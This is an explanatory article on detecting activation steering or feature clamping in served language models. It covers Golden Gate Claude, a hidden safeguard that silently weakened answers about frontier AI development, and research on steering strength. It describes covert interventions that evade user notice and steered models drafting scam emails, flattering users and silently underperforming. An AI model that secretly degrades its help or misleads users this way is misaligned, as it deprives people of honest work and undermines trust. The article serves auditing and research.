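# Detecting a clamped or steered feature in a served language model

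## What does it mean to clamp or steer a feature in a served model?

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering the numbers it computes while it runs, without changing the user's prompt or the stored model. Clamping is a kind of steering that holds one internal quantity, called a feature, at a chosen value whatever the input. Researchers developed both techniques to study and control models. Clamping became widely known in 2024 through Golden Gate Claude, a version of Anthropic's chatbot with an amplified feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. A company that serves a model can also clamp or steer its features without announcing it. Whether anyone outside the company could notice depends on what the intervention changes and how much of the system the company exposes.

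### From text to features

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a raw score (a logit) for every token that could come next and converts the scores into probabilities. The logarithm of each probability is a log-probability. The serving software then picks either the most probable token or a random one weighted by the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

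A language model turns tokens into scores through a stack of layers. Most current language models are transformers, in which every token has its own vector, a long list of numbers that each layer revises. Researchers call this vector the residual stream, and they call the numbers a model computes along the way its activations. *CircuitSteer* (2026) writes the update as new h = h + F(h), where h is the vector and F(h) is the layer's correction to it. The correction can draw on earlier tokens but never on later ones. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, illustrate this with the word "bar", which has the same internal representation in a sentence about closing times as in one about metal, because the words that settle its meaning come after it. The additive design makes steering easy, because anything an engineer adds to the stream at one layer is carried to all the layers above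 it.

A single number in the residual stream rarely means much by itself. Interpretability researchers mostly assume that concepts correspond to directions, which are patterns across all the numbers at once. This is the linear representation hypothesis. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more than thousands of directions if they only need to be almost perpendicular. The superposition hypothesis is that networks use these extra directions to represent more concepts than they have dimensions. In these terms, a feature is a direction that tends to be active when some concept is present.

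To find features, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features, with few active at once. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes three autoencoders trained on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model. In each autoencoder, an encoder computes a value for each feature from the activation vector h, using f = max(0, w·h + b), where w and b are learned in training. A decoder then approximates h by adding up the features' directions, each multiplied by its feature's value. Training penalises both reconstruction error and feature activity, so nearly all features are zero nearly all the time. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, but on average fewer than 300 were active on any one token. The reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations,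 which leaves a sizeable error term. One feature responded most strongly to references to the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and in images, and weakly to other San Francisco landmarks.

### Adding a vector and clamping a feature

The simplest form of steering adds the same vector to the residual stream at a chosen layer:

h' = h + αv

Here v is the steering vector and α is its strength. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Activation Addition*, obtained v by running a model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtracting one set of activations from the other. Adding the difference back while the model wrote something else pushed its text towards positive sentiment. It is now more common to average the difference over many contrasting examples. An engineer can also use the direction of a single sparse autoencoder feature as v. *Mechanistic Knobs in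 LLMs* (2026) notes that the company can then compute the vector once and store it, so no autoencoder has to run while the model serves users.

The value of α is hard to interpret without knowing the length of the residual vectors. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports average lengths, at the layers it steers, of about 1,577 for a Qwen model, 772 for a Gemma model and 35 for a Llama model. Adding a vector of length 10 is therefore a change of about 0.6% in the Qwen model and nearly 30% in the Llama model.

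Clamping starts from the autoencoder's breakdown of h. Templeton and colleagues split the residual vector into the reconstruction and the leftover error, replaced the value of one feature in the reconstruction with a value of their choosing, kept the error as it was, and passed the sum on to the layers above. Everything except the chosen feature cancels, so the whole operation reduces to

h' = h + (c − f(x))d

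where f(x) is the value the feature would naturally have on the input x, d is the feature's direction and c is the value imposed. Since only f(x) has to come from the autoencoder, a provider that clamps one feature needs just one row of the encoder at serving time, which is a trivial amount of computation.

A small example shows how these two similar formulas differ. Let c = α = 10 and v = d. Suppose a bridge feature has a natural value, in arbitrary units, of 0 on a word in a bread recipe, 0.4 on a mention of another San Francisco sight, and 2 on the name of the bridge itself.

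| Token from | Natural value | Clamping adds | Value after clamping | Additive steering adds | Value after additive steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bread recipe | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Another city sight | 0.4 | 9.6 | 10 | 10 | 10.4 |
| The bridge | 2 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 12 |

Under additive steering, the feature's value still rises and falls with the text, but from a higher base, while clamping holds it constant. The two interventions have the same effect on the bread recipe, and usually on other text unrelated to the concept, because a feature's natural value is zero on most text. An outsider would have to look at text about the concept to tell them apart.

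Templeton and colleagues applied their clamps at every token of every input and measured c in multiples of the feature's highest value on the autoencoder's training data. They typically tried values between −10 and 10, and usually had to go beyond the feature's natural range to get interesting effects. They guess that this is because related features normally fire together, so one feature acting alone has to be unnaturally strong to have the same effect. Negative values push the model away from a concept. When they clamped a feature for AI assistants at −2 times its maximum and asked Claude 3 Sonnet who it was, the model claimed to be a person.

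Neither formula has to be applied at constant strength. In *In-Distribution Steering*, Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025) note that a fixed α is too weak for some inputs and too strong for others, so they compute a new one for each token. Steering can also be conditional, meaning that it is applied only to requests that meet some condition. The same paper describes an earlier method that steers only when a classifier's output passes a threshold. Activation capping, which is closely related to clamping, intervenes only when activations along one direction leave their normal range. In a study covered by The Decoder in January 2026 (*Anthropic study finds that role prompts can push AI chatbots out of...*), capping cut harmful responses by nearly 60% without hurting benchmark scores. Providers can therefore have legitimate reasons to run such interventions, and detecting one does not by itself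 show misconduct.

### How far the picture of directions holds

It is only approximately true that a model has one direction per concept, such as "the bridge feature", and that pushing further along it gives more of the concept. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives direct counterexamples. Hewitt trained a single vector that steers for four different tasks, including writing in a negative tone, depending only on its strength. He also trained two vectors that steer for different tasks separately but for an unrelated third task when added together.

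Hewitt went looking for vectors that behave nonlinearly, but he rejects the objection that directions taken from an autoencoder or from averaged activations would behave more linearly. He sees no reason to call those directions more natural, and vectors trained the way he trained his tend to steer better. He does grant that additive steering and simple linear classifiers work well in practice, and that his constructions do not rule out some truly linear directions. The experiments show that linear behaviour can't be assumed, but not how often it fails for the features a company would be likely to amplify. An auditor who knows which vector a company adds may therefore be unable to tell its effect without also knowing the strength.

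Inferring a steering vector from its effect is also unreliable. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue that many different vectors produce indistinguishable behaviour. In their tests, vectors changed by adding a component at right angles to the original steered almost as well. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla used an autoencoder to break down steering vectors for 950 concepts in a small Gemma model into features. The feature for the same concept was among the top 20 in at most 0.4% of cases. Clamping a concept's feature and adding a vector that steers for the concept can therefore be quite different operations inside the model, even when the resulting text is similar.

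Steering also often fails. Gao (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering*, asks why the same vector works on one sample and fails on the next. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that steering was least reliable for behaviours that a straight line approximates badly. Templeton and colleagues thought their catalogue of features was quite likely orders of magnitude short of complete, so an auditor's autoencoder may lack the clamped or steered feature.

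Even superposition is disputed. In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) relays a claim by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition and that most neurons in large models have one central function. Some interpretability researchers responded coolly to the claim. The dispute matters little for steering, because the formulas are the same whether a working direction comes from an autoencoder or a single neuron.

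### Steering among the other parts of a served model

A served model is the whole system that answers a user. It includes the weights (the numbers fixed in training), a hidden prompt that the provider places before the user's message, any interventions at runtime, filters, and the sampling step that picks each token. Many services also retrieve documents and insert them into the prompt, and some route requests among several models. A provider can change the answers at any of these points.

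| Where the provider intervenes | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (fine-tuning) | The stored numbers, and through them the activations | The prompt and the sampling rule |
| Hidden prompt | The tokens ahead of the user's message | The weights and the way each layer computes |
| Retrieved text | Tokens inserted for one request | The weights and the standing hidden prompt |
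| Steering | Activations from the steered layer upwards | The weights, the prompt and, for the same text, activations below that layer |
| Logit adjustment | The scores of particular tokens after the last layer | The weights, the prompt and, for the same text, all activations in the layers |
| Sampling | The choice among the possible tokens | Everything above and, for the same text, the logits too |
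| Routing | Which model answers | The original model, which never receives the request |

The table's comparisons are for the same text because once any intervention changes one token of the answer, the model computes everything after it from different text, so all later activations differ. A clean comparison requires feeding identical tokens to both systems.

*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) distinguishes steering from fine-tuning, because it changes no parameters, and from putting instructions or examples in the prompt, because it adds no tokens. The distinction from fine-tuning is less sharp when a provider adds the same vector to every token. Turner and colleagues liken steering vectors to "virtual bias terms", a bias being a constant that a layer adds to its result, and the provider could store the vector in the weights as a bias and get identical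 output. Clamping can't be replaced by a constant bias, because the amount it adds depends on f(x).

A provider that only wants a topic to come up in answers can more easily instruct the model in its prompt than clamp or steer a feature. Jørgensen and Hansen found that steering with well-chosen features came close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains relatively few parameters, on the AxBench benchmark, but still did worse than prompting. A topic that keeps coming up is therefore weak evidence of steering in particular, because prompting or fine-tuning could also cause it.

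### What an outsider can observe

How much an auditor can learn depends first on their level of access. An auditor with text-only access sends prompts and reads the answers, as any chatbot customer does. With log-probability access, the auditor also sees token probabilities, sometimes only for the few most likely tokens. With activation access, the auditor can read the numbers inside the model as it processes text. This normally requires running the model oneself or getting the provider's cooperation.

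Almost every test also needs a reference model for comparison, which is a copy or an earlier record of the model that the auditor believes to be unsteered. Anyone with enough hardware can run a copy of a model with published weights. For a closed model, the reference may be only a file of old answers, and any ordinary update made since they were recorded will also look like a difference. One simple quantity to compare is the intrusion rate, the share of answers to unrelated prompts in which a given concept appears.

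Detection means establishing that the served model differs from the reference model, and attribution means establishing what caused the difference. Suppose the served model mentions bridges in 5% of its answers about cooking, and the reference model almost never does. With enough answers, this is sufficient for detection but not for attribution, because the provider could have clamped a feature, added a line to the hidden prompt or fine-tuned the model on travel guides.

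A test that flagged every model would catch all the steered ones, so a detection test also needs a low false positive rate, which is the share of unsteered models it flags as steered. At a rate of 1%, an auditor who checks 1,000 unsteered services should expect about ten false positives, which could easily outnumber the true cases if covert steering is rare.

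## What have acknowledged cases looked like to users?

Most of what the public knows about interventions inside a served model comes from two Anthropic releases. In May 2024, the company put Golden Gate Claude online, announced that it had amplified a feature, and picked one whose effect was obvious. In June 2026, it released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard that was meant to go unnoticed by users and may have used steering.

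### Golden Gate Claude

Templeton and colleagues published their catalogue of Claude 3 Sonnet's features on 21 May 2024. The Golden Gate Bridge feature was number 31164353 in their largest autoencoder. Later that week, Anthropic let visitors to its chat site click a bridge logo to talk to a version of the model with that feature turned up. Anthropic kept it online for 24 hours.

The label "Golden Gate Bridge" fits the feature only at the top of its range. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that Anthropic's own automated scoring rates the median passage on which the feature is active as irrelevant to the bridge, but accepts that the label is right at very high values. Those values matter here because Templeton and colleagues clamped the feature at ten times its maximum on the training data in their main experiment with it. This was the top of the range they usually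 tried.

Anthropic gave no such figure for the public demo, which may have used the same setting or a weaker one. Nobody can therefore match users' conversations to a particular strength, although the visible signs depend heavily on it.

When Anthropic amplified the feature and asked Claude about its physical form, it replied "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" and described the bridge as its body. Claude would normally answer that it was an AI model and had no physical form. For the public demo, Anthropic told users to expect the bridge in replies to most queries. For example, the model would recommend spending $10 on the toll to drive across the bridge, and it would respond to a request for a love story with one about a car that longs to cross it on a foggy day.

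Users got similar responses. In *Golden Gate Claude*, the software developer Simon Willison describes asking for names for a pet pelican. The first suggestion was "Golden Gate", in honour of the bird's orange colour and "beautiful suspension cables". A recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels included wiping away any fog and pouring the chocolate over the bridge.

In other conversations that users posted, references to the bridge replaced the answer entirely. The model's instructions for changing a carburettor began with closing the bridge. It gave San Francisco as the capital of Australia and said the easiest way to work out a third of 555 was to drive across the bridge.

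The effect also extended to things associated with the bridge, such as fog, San Francisco and 1937, the year it opened. One user got a short biography of Michael Jackson that said he was born in San Francisco in 1927 before it mentioned the bridge. Another answer dated Apple's founding to 1937. Anthropic had found that features for Alcatraz, the Golden State Warriors and the 1906 earthquake lie close to the bridge feature, so the clamp may have also strengthened some related concepts. But a model that has just written "San Francisco" would probably move toward related topics anyway. Either way, an auditor who searched only for the bridge's name would have undercounted the effect.

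The effect also varied by question. One user reported that the model still gave good answers to questions unrelated to bridges, such as how to build a PC, with perhaps one stray mention of the bridge. It gave an ordinary reply when asked for its favourite Bible verse. When someone asked how to hot-wire a car, it refused as usual and then offered photos of the bridge.

Golden Gate Claude's text stayed fluent throughout. A member of a neuroscience lab at the University of California, San Francisco, collected its odd replies and asked another Claude model to diagnose them as if they came from a patient with dementia. The mock report, in UCSF NeuroAI Lab's *Interpreting LLMs by Anthropic*, listed constant returns to one subject, related but wrong words, and a lack of insight, alongside intact grammar. This is weak evidence because the author chose the examples and the framing invited a diagnosis.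 But the intact grammar matches the conversations users posted, so Golden Gate Claude could easily have passed a test for garbled or repetitive text.

### Replies in which the model corrected itself

In some of the posted conversations, the model seems to acknowledge a mistake. In an answer about Apple, it wrote that it had got confused and promised the real facts, then described the bridge as one of the company's early products. In another answer, it called Narendra Modi the president of the United States, then corrected this to president of India, although he is prime minister. It went on to say that he was governor of the San Francisco area in the 1930s.

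One user reported promising the model a reward for not mentioning the bridge and telling it to check its work as it wrote. When asked for the countries of the European Union, the model listed counties around the bridge instead. It then repeatedly acknowledged the failure, tried again and failed.

A model could produce all of these corrections by reading its own text and noticing, as a human reader would, that the answer had wandered from the question. In these replies, the model never attributes the digression to an intervention, which would be a much more informative report. The replies do show that recognising an error was not enough to stop it, because the clamp was still in force when the model started its next attempt.

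All of this evidence is anecdotal. People post the funniest replies, and nobody appears to have published an intrusion rate for the most famous steered model, measured over a fixed set of prompts. The conversations show that certain things can happen under strong steering, but not how often.

Users also had to trust Anthropic's explanation of the cause. Anthropic stressed that it had not used traditional fine-tuning or a system prompt telling Claude to pretend to be a bridge. The published research makes that easy to believe, but the conversations don't prove it. At least one user remarked at the time that a system prompt telling the model to keep talking about the bridge would be an easier way to get the same result.

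Golden Gate Claude is also a misleadingly easy example because the amplified feature represented a topic. In the same research, Anthropic amplified features connected with behaviour. One responds to scam emails, and turning it up far enough made Claude draft a scam email that it would normally refuse to write. Another responds to sycophantic praise, and turning it up made Claude flatter a user who claimed to have invented the phrase "Stop and smell the roses" instead of correcting them. A user who received that flattery would see no out-of-place topic in the answer, only the excessive agreeableness that is common in chatbots.

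### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

An intervention that makes answers worse is harder still to recognise. Anthropic announced one on 9 June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 was the general-release version of Claude Mythos 5, with the same weights and extra safeguards. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to vetted partners because of its capabilities in areas such as hacking.

Most of those safeguards were visible. Separate systems called classifiers screened requests for topics in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers. When a classifier flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user got a notice. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, quotes Anthropic in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* as saying that more than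 95% of sessions had no such fallback.

Requests for help with developing frontier language models were handled differently. These included requests about pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) pipelines, infrastructure for training across many machines, and AI chip design. In the original system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, Anthropic wrote that the safeguards for these requests "will not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still answer the requests itself, but less effectively. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original paragraph at length. The paragraph listed three kinds of method: prompt modification, steering vectors and parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which includes LoRA.

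Before the launch, Anthropic estimated that the safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. By this estimate, most customers would never have encountered them, though a laboratory training large models might have encountered them often. Outsiders had no way to check the figures.

Anthropic gave two reasons for the restriction. It worried about speeding up other developers of powerful AI who might lack comparable safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models, but it argued that technical enforcement would also reach the people most willing to break the terms.

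Anthropic explained why it had hidden the restriction only after the complaints, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*. Users can probe a visible safeguard by rewording a request until the notice stops appearing, which shows them where the classifier's boundary is. Such a safeguard therefore has to be robust, and that takes time to build. Anthropic said that an invisible safeguard could be aimed more narrowly, which let it release the model quickly "with very few false positives".

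The argument about probing is sound as far as it goes, but the missing notice also stops honest users from discovering mistakes. In *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, published in his newsletter Understanding AI, Timothy Lee writes that he asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after the launch and was downgraded to the older model. He knew at once that the biology classifier had misfired, and so did his readers. If the hidden safeguard had misfired on an equally innocent question about machine learning, the user would have received a poor answer and had no reason to report it. Anthropic's word is the only support for the claim that there are very few false positives.

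### The reaction and the change of policy

The paragraph was on page 13 of a 319-page document, but a commenter pasted it into a Hacker News thread titled *System Card* 52 minutes after the thread opened on the day of the release. Fortune reporter Sharon Goldman (2026) writes in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that researchers, developers and policy specialists were attacking the paragraph on social media within hours.

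Some of the anger was about competition. Jeremy Howard of the research group fast.ai objected that Anthropic would use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, wrote that the policy strengthened the case that AI safety was a cover for monopolistic behaviour.

Other complaints were about the secrecy. According to Understanding AI, critics feared that academics could no longer benchmark the model reliably. A researcher who tests Fable 5 on tasks close to the restricted area can't know whether a low score reflects the model's ability or the safeguard. Lambert argued that a model that becomes less intelligent without notice is "categorically misaligned". He thought Anthropic had the right to use the visible filters for biology and cybersecurity, and he asked why AI research didn't have the same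 kind of classifier.

Anthropic changed the policy late on Wednesday 10 June, the day after the release. A spokesperson told Goldman that "we made the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. The company would still restrict help with frontier model development, but flagged requests would fall back to Opus 4.8 and the user would see this every time. In his newsletter, Lambert credited Anthropic with changing quickly but said this did not fully repair the broken trust. Willison welcomed the visibility but wished the company had dropped the whole category of refusals.

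The changelog in Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) records the replacement in an entry for 11 June. According to the card, the web, desktop and mobile apps now send the request to the most recent Opus model and show a notice naming the model that answered. The main API blocks the request by default and returns a machine-readable reason. Developers can choose to have an Opus model answer instead, and the response then records the switch.

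The hidden version was official policy for less than two days. Anthropic said only that the change would start that week, so it is unclear exactly when the hidden version stopped affecting requests.

### Which method acted on a request?

Fable 5 is not a confirmed case of covert steering. Anthropic wrote that it would limit effectiveness "through methods such as" the three it named, so it may have used all of them, one of them, or something else. It did not publish a steering vector, layer or strength, or explain how the system chose a method for a given request. A user who received a weakened answer could have been seeing an unmodified model's response to an altered prompt.

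The revised card narrows this down only slightly. In a section on model welfare, Anthropic describes the first version as a "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". That description could fit steering, a changed prompt, or a small set of fine-tuned weights that the serving software switches on for certain requests.

The same section contains the only public description of visible side effects. Early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures and what Anthropic calls apparent distress. The company compared the behaviour to "answer thrashing", a pattern it had documented in an earlier model. It then tracked signs of distress in the model's outputs and, using probes, in its activations. With the launched version of the safeguard, the model showed no more of these signs than it did without the safeguard.

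Anthropic did this out of concern for the model, not to hide the intervention. Still, it suggests that a company can find and remove the crude side effects of a runtime intervention in testing, before any customer sees them. An outsider who looks for floundering like Golden Gate Claude's may be looking for something the provider has already fixed.

### Did anyone find the Fable 5 safeguard by testing?

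Users probably didn't detect the hidden safeguard from Fable 5's behavior, although one report implies that someone did. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* says researchers noticed that Fable 5 quietly rerouted certain requests to a lesser model, and that the restriction was missing from the documentation. Both details conflict with the original card, in which Anthropic documented the restriction and specified that Fable 5 would not fall back to another model. The report may have confused the hidden safeguard with the visible ones, which did reroute requests. Goldman, Willison, Lambert and Lee all trace the outcry to the paragraph in the card, and none of them describes a test that exposed the safeguard.

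Outsiders had at most about three days to detect the hidden version. The policy changed quickly, and Anthropic also suspended all access to Fable 5 on 12 June after a US export-control directive, according to *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, an archive page for the card from the software vendor Bike4Mind. Nobody caught the hidden version in that time, but this is weak evidence about whether a determined auditor could have done so in three months.

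The comparison with Golden Gate Claude gives better reasons to expect difficulty.

| | Golden Gate Claude | Original Fable 5 safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Requests affected | All requests to the demo | About 0.03% of traffic, by Anthropic's estimate |
| Intended effect | The bridge appears in most answers | Less effective help with frontier model development |
| Method | Amplification of one feature | Prompt modification, steering vectors, fine-tuning or similar |
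| Strength | No figure for the demo; ten times the maximum in the paper | No figure |
| Notice to users | A public announcement and a logo to click | A paragraph in the system card, and nothing in the answer |
| Known examples of affected answers | Many, from Anthropic and from users | No confirmed ones |

Users could tell that something was wrong with Golden Gate Claude without a reference model, because they knew that a suspension bridge had no place in an answer about pretzels. They have no similar shared standard for how good an answer about distributed training should be. A mediocre answer may come from a safeguard, a vague question, an unlucky sample or a gap in what the model knows.

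The obvious reference for Fable 5 was Mythos 5, which has the same weights, but the public couldn't use it. Anthropic could, and it published scores of 88.0% for Mythos 5 and 84.3% for Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of coding tasks. A visible safeguard had sent 20.9% of the Fable 5 trials to Opus 4.8, which scored 82.7% by itself. Anyone able to run both configurations would have seen the 3.7-point gap and could have traced it to the trials sent to Opus 4.8.

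A safeguard that acts on three requests in 10,000 would hardly change the score on a general benchmark like this one. To detect it, a tester would have had to guess the restricted subjects and write many tasks about them. Even then, the only public comparison would have been with weaker or unrelated models. If Fable 5 had beaten Opus 4.8 everywhere except in the design of training infrastructure, that would have been suspicious, but a new model can also have an ordinary weak spot, and there were no older records of Fable 5 to compare it with.

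Users sometimes notice an undisclosed change when it affects many of them. Earlier in 2026, as Goldman recalls, Anthropic faced a wave of complaints after it quietly changed its programming tool Claude Code and developers found that the tool performed worse. But complaints are a poor way to detect a change as narrow as the Fable 5 safeguard. Once people had read the card, any disappointing answer about machine learning could look like sabotage because they had no way to tell affected answers from ordinary bad ones, and some users were sure that the true rate was far above 0.03%.

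## How do the visible signs change with the strength of steering?

Researchers who vary the strength of steering see its effects appear in a fairly regular order. Weak steering changes nothing that a reader would notice. As the strength rises, words related to the concept become somewhat more common, and then the concept appears in answers to unrelated questions. At still higher strengths, the text breaks down into repetition. The range of strengths between no visible effect and broken text can be narrow, and it varies with the prompt, the concept and the model.

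### The Eiffel Tower Llama

In *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, Louapre (2025) tried to reproduce Golden Gate Claude with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model with published weights. Louapre picked a feature for the Eiffel Tower in layer 15 of 32. The feature's highest recorded value on the autoencoder's training data was 4.77.

Louapre added the feature's direction to the residual stream at strengths from 0 to about 14 and had the model answer 50 ordinary requests at each strength. A second language model gave every answer separate grades from 0 to 2 for mentioning the tower, doing what the user asked, and fluency. He also measured how many three-word sequences were repeats.

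Below a strength of 5, the answers were almost the same as the unsteered model's and did not mention the tower. Between 5 and 10, the answers mentioned the tower more and more often, while the other two grades fell abruptly. The threshold was at about 7 to 9, roughly half the typical length of the residual vector at that layer. Above 10, mentions of the tower became rarer again because the model had stopped writing sentences. It produced strings such as "E E E E E", which repeat the first token of "Eiffel".

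The best compromise was a strength of 8.5, which Louapre then tested on 400 requests. For comparison, he used a system prompt to instruct the unsteered model to refer to the tower in every answer.

| | Steered at 8.5 | Instructed by prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions of the tower (0 to 2) | 1.03 | Higher |
| Doing what the user asked (0 to 2) | 1.35 | Higher |
| Fluency (0 to 2) | 0.78 | 1.55 |
| Harmonic mean of the three grades | 0.44 | 1.67 |

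On average, about 27% of the three-word sequences in the steered answers were repeats. A reader would have noticed something wrong with many of these answers even without paying attention to the tower.

Some of this damage came from the sampling settings. When Louapre made the sampling less random and penalised tokens the model had already used, repetition fell and fluency improved, without reducing references to the tower. Any provider can change these settings, so a steered service may show much less repetition than a laboratory test at the same strength. Clamping the feature instead of adding its direction also produced more references to the tower without hurting fluency, although earlier work on Gemma models had found clamping less effective.

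Louapre's best setting was less than twice the feature's maximum, and strengths above 20, about four times the maximum, nearly always produced gibberish. Anthropic clamped the bridge feature at ten times its maximum and still got fluent text. The reason for this difference is unclear. Claude 3 Sonnet may have been more robust than a small Llama model. The multiples may also not be comparable. If the bridge feature's maximum was a smaller fraction of the length of Claude's residual vectors, clamping at ten times that maximum could have changed those vectors by a similar proportion.

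### Why the signs appear in this order

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, explain much of this progression with a simplified model in which a single linear step turns the vector for the text so far into logits. Adding αv to that vector changes each token's logit by an amount proportional to α. The steered probability of a token z is then

p_α(z) = p(z) · e^(αM(z)) / S

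Here p(z) is the token's probability without steering, and S is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. M(z) is the token's average log-probability in texts about the concept minus its average in the contrasting texts used to build the steering vector.

A token gains probability as long as its M is above the average M of the tokens the model is currently likely to pick. That average climbs as α rises, so most tokens that gain at first later lose. Only the tokens with the highest M keep gaining. Suppose a model is partway through a recipe and has just three possible next tokens, with these invented values:

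| Next token | M | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 2 | α = 4 | α = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "butter" | 0 | 98.99% | 97.3% | 62.8% | 2.1% | under 0.01% |
| "Paris" | 2 | 1% | 2.7% | 34.6% | 63.3% | 3.2% |
| "Eiffel" | 3 | 0.01% | 0.04% | 2.6% | 34.6% | 96.8% |

At α = 0.5, the probability of "Eiffel" has more than quadrupled, but the word is still too rare for a reader to notice the change. At α = 2, the loosely related word "Paris" has gained far more probability than "Eiffel" because it was more likely to begin with. This tilt in word choice matches an answer Louapre got when he asked for business ideas at a strength of 8. The answer never mentioned the tower but seemed vaguely inspired by French food and culture.

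Fixation then sets in quickly, partly because the model has many chances to bring up the concept in each answer. A word with a 0.01% chance of appearing at each token will turn up in about 2% of 200-token answers, but raising that chance to 1% makes it turn up in about 87%. Each mention also makes related words more likely later in the answer.

At α = 8, one token has almost all the probability. Words like "the" and "of" are about equally common in texts on any subject, so steering doesn't favor them, and they can't become the most likely token where grammar requires them. Real transformers also rescale the residual vector before each layer uses it, so if αv is much longer than the original vector, little of the original remains. In a derivation by Taimeskhanov and colleagues, the next-token probabilities stop depending on the input at very large strengths. A model in that state can't respond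 to what it has just written, so it tends to repeat itself.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues assume in their theory that every concept has a separate set of words and that each text is about one concept. They admit this is unrealistic, but they checked their predictions on eleven language models, including modern ones.

The simplified model also has no layers after the steered one. In a real model, the later layers were trained on the activations that normally occur, and Vogels and colleagues warn that strong steering pushes activations outside that distribution and risks collapse. Their method collects activations from prompts where the model already shows the desired behaviour and marks out a region that contains 95% of them. For each token, it steers as strongly as possible without leaving that region. A provider using such a method would be less likely to produce broken text.

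### Lost knowledge and effects on other topics

A steered model can also lose knowledge while its text stays readable. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features related to social bias and politics, each steered at nine strengths from −20 to 20. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, was highest between −5 and 5 and dropped sharply outside that range. The range was the same for all 29 features, which surprised the researchers. At the extremes, the model sometimes became unusable.

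If these strengths are on the same scale as the clamps in the original research, as Anthropic's description implies, clamping the bridge feature to ten times its maximum put it far outside the safe range. That would fit the fluent but false answers that users of Golden Gate Claude posted. Claude apparently became unreliable about facts while it could still write well, whereas the small Llama model lost fluency as soon as it mentioned the tower frequently. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also cite work by Stickland and others in which strong steering sometimes hurt performance about as much as halving pretraining compute.

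Within the safe range, steering changed answers on subjects that seemed unrelated to the feature. Raising a feature for discussions of gender bias from −5 to 5 increased a measure of gender bias by 10%, but it also increased a measure of age bias by 13%. A feature for opposition to abortion raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50%. It also raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigration changed that share by only 3.9%.

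These side effects make it hard for an auditor to know where to look. A user who asked this steered model about immigration would get different opinions and probably no mention of abortion. The researchers chose features by the texts that activate them and concluded that those texts do not reliably predict what a feature will do when amplified. They tested only 29 features out of millions and estimated each probability from ten samples per question, so they could have missed small effects.

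General tests can miss such changes too. Goyal and Daumé, who study steering meant to stop models refusing harmless requests, therefore separate two kinds of damage. The first is the loss of fluency and unrelated abilities, which standard benchmarks are designed to catch. The second is damage to behaviour close to the target. For example, a steered model could pass all those benchmarks but no longer refuse requests that really are dangerous.

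### Changes in style and argument

Some changes are too subtle to notice in a single answer but show up across many. In *When Steering Shifts Discourse*, Adarsh, Huang and colleagues (2026) steered Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of 8 to 9 billion parameters towards or away from 11 behaviours, such as seeking wealth or preferring immediate rewards. They compared each steered answer with the same model's unsteered answer to the same question. A language model graded both answers on 15 properties of the writing, including formality, repetition and use of evidence.

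Of 495 statistical tests, 86% found a significant difference. Steered answers were more ambiguous in 94% of the ambiguity tests, were more contradictory in 91% of the contradiction tests, and used more metaphors in 76% of the metaphor tests. They also tended to be less formal and give less evidence, but much less consistently. Repetition increased in 61% of the repetition tests, mostly in Qwen and Gemma.

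The number of extra metaphors hardly depended on the strength of steering, so they were already present at the weakest settings tested. Most of the other changes grew with strength. None of them correlated strongly with perplexity, a standard measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. A check for improbable text alone would therefore miss most of the changes.

These differences would be hard to use without a reference model. Plenty of unsteered models write ambiguous answers, and steering moved some properties in opposite directions in different models. For example, it made Qwen's answers look more deeply reasoned and Llama's and Gemma's less so. The grading is also imperfect, since the language model's grades agreed only moderately with a human's for most properties.

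A provider may be able to remove some of the changes. Adarsh and colleagues added a second steering vector to cancel one unwanted change at a time, which restored the original grade in 78% of cases. The model kept its steered preference in about 93% of those successful cases. Repetition was the hardest change to remove, with a success rate of 48%.

### Broader misbehaviour

Steering can also make a model misbehave well beyond the subject of the steering vector. Researchers call this emergent misalignment when it follows fine-tuning, as when a model trained to write insecure code starts giving harmful answers on other subjects. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect from steering, without changes to the tested model's weights.

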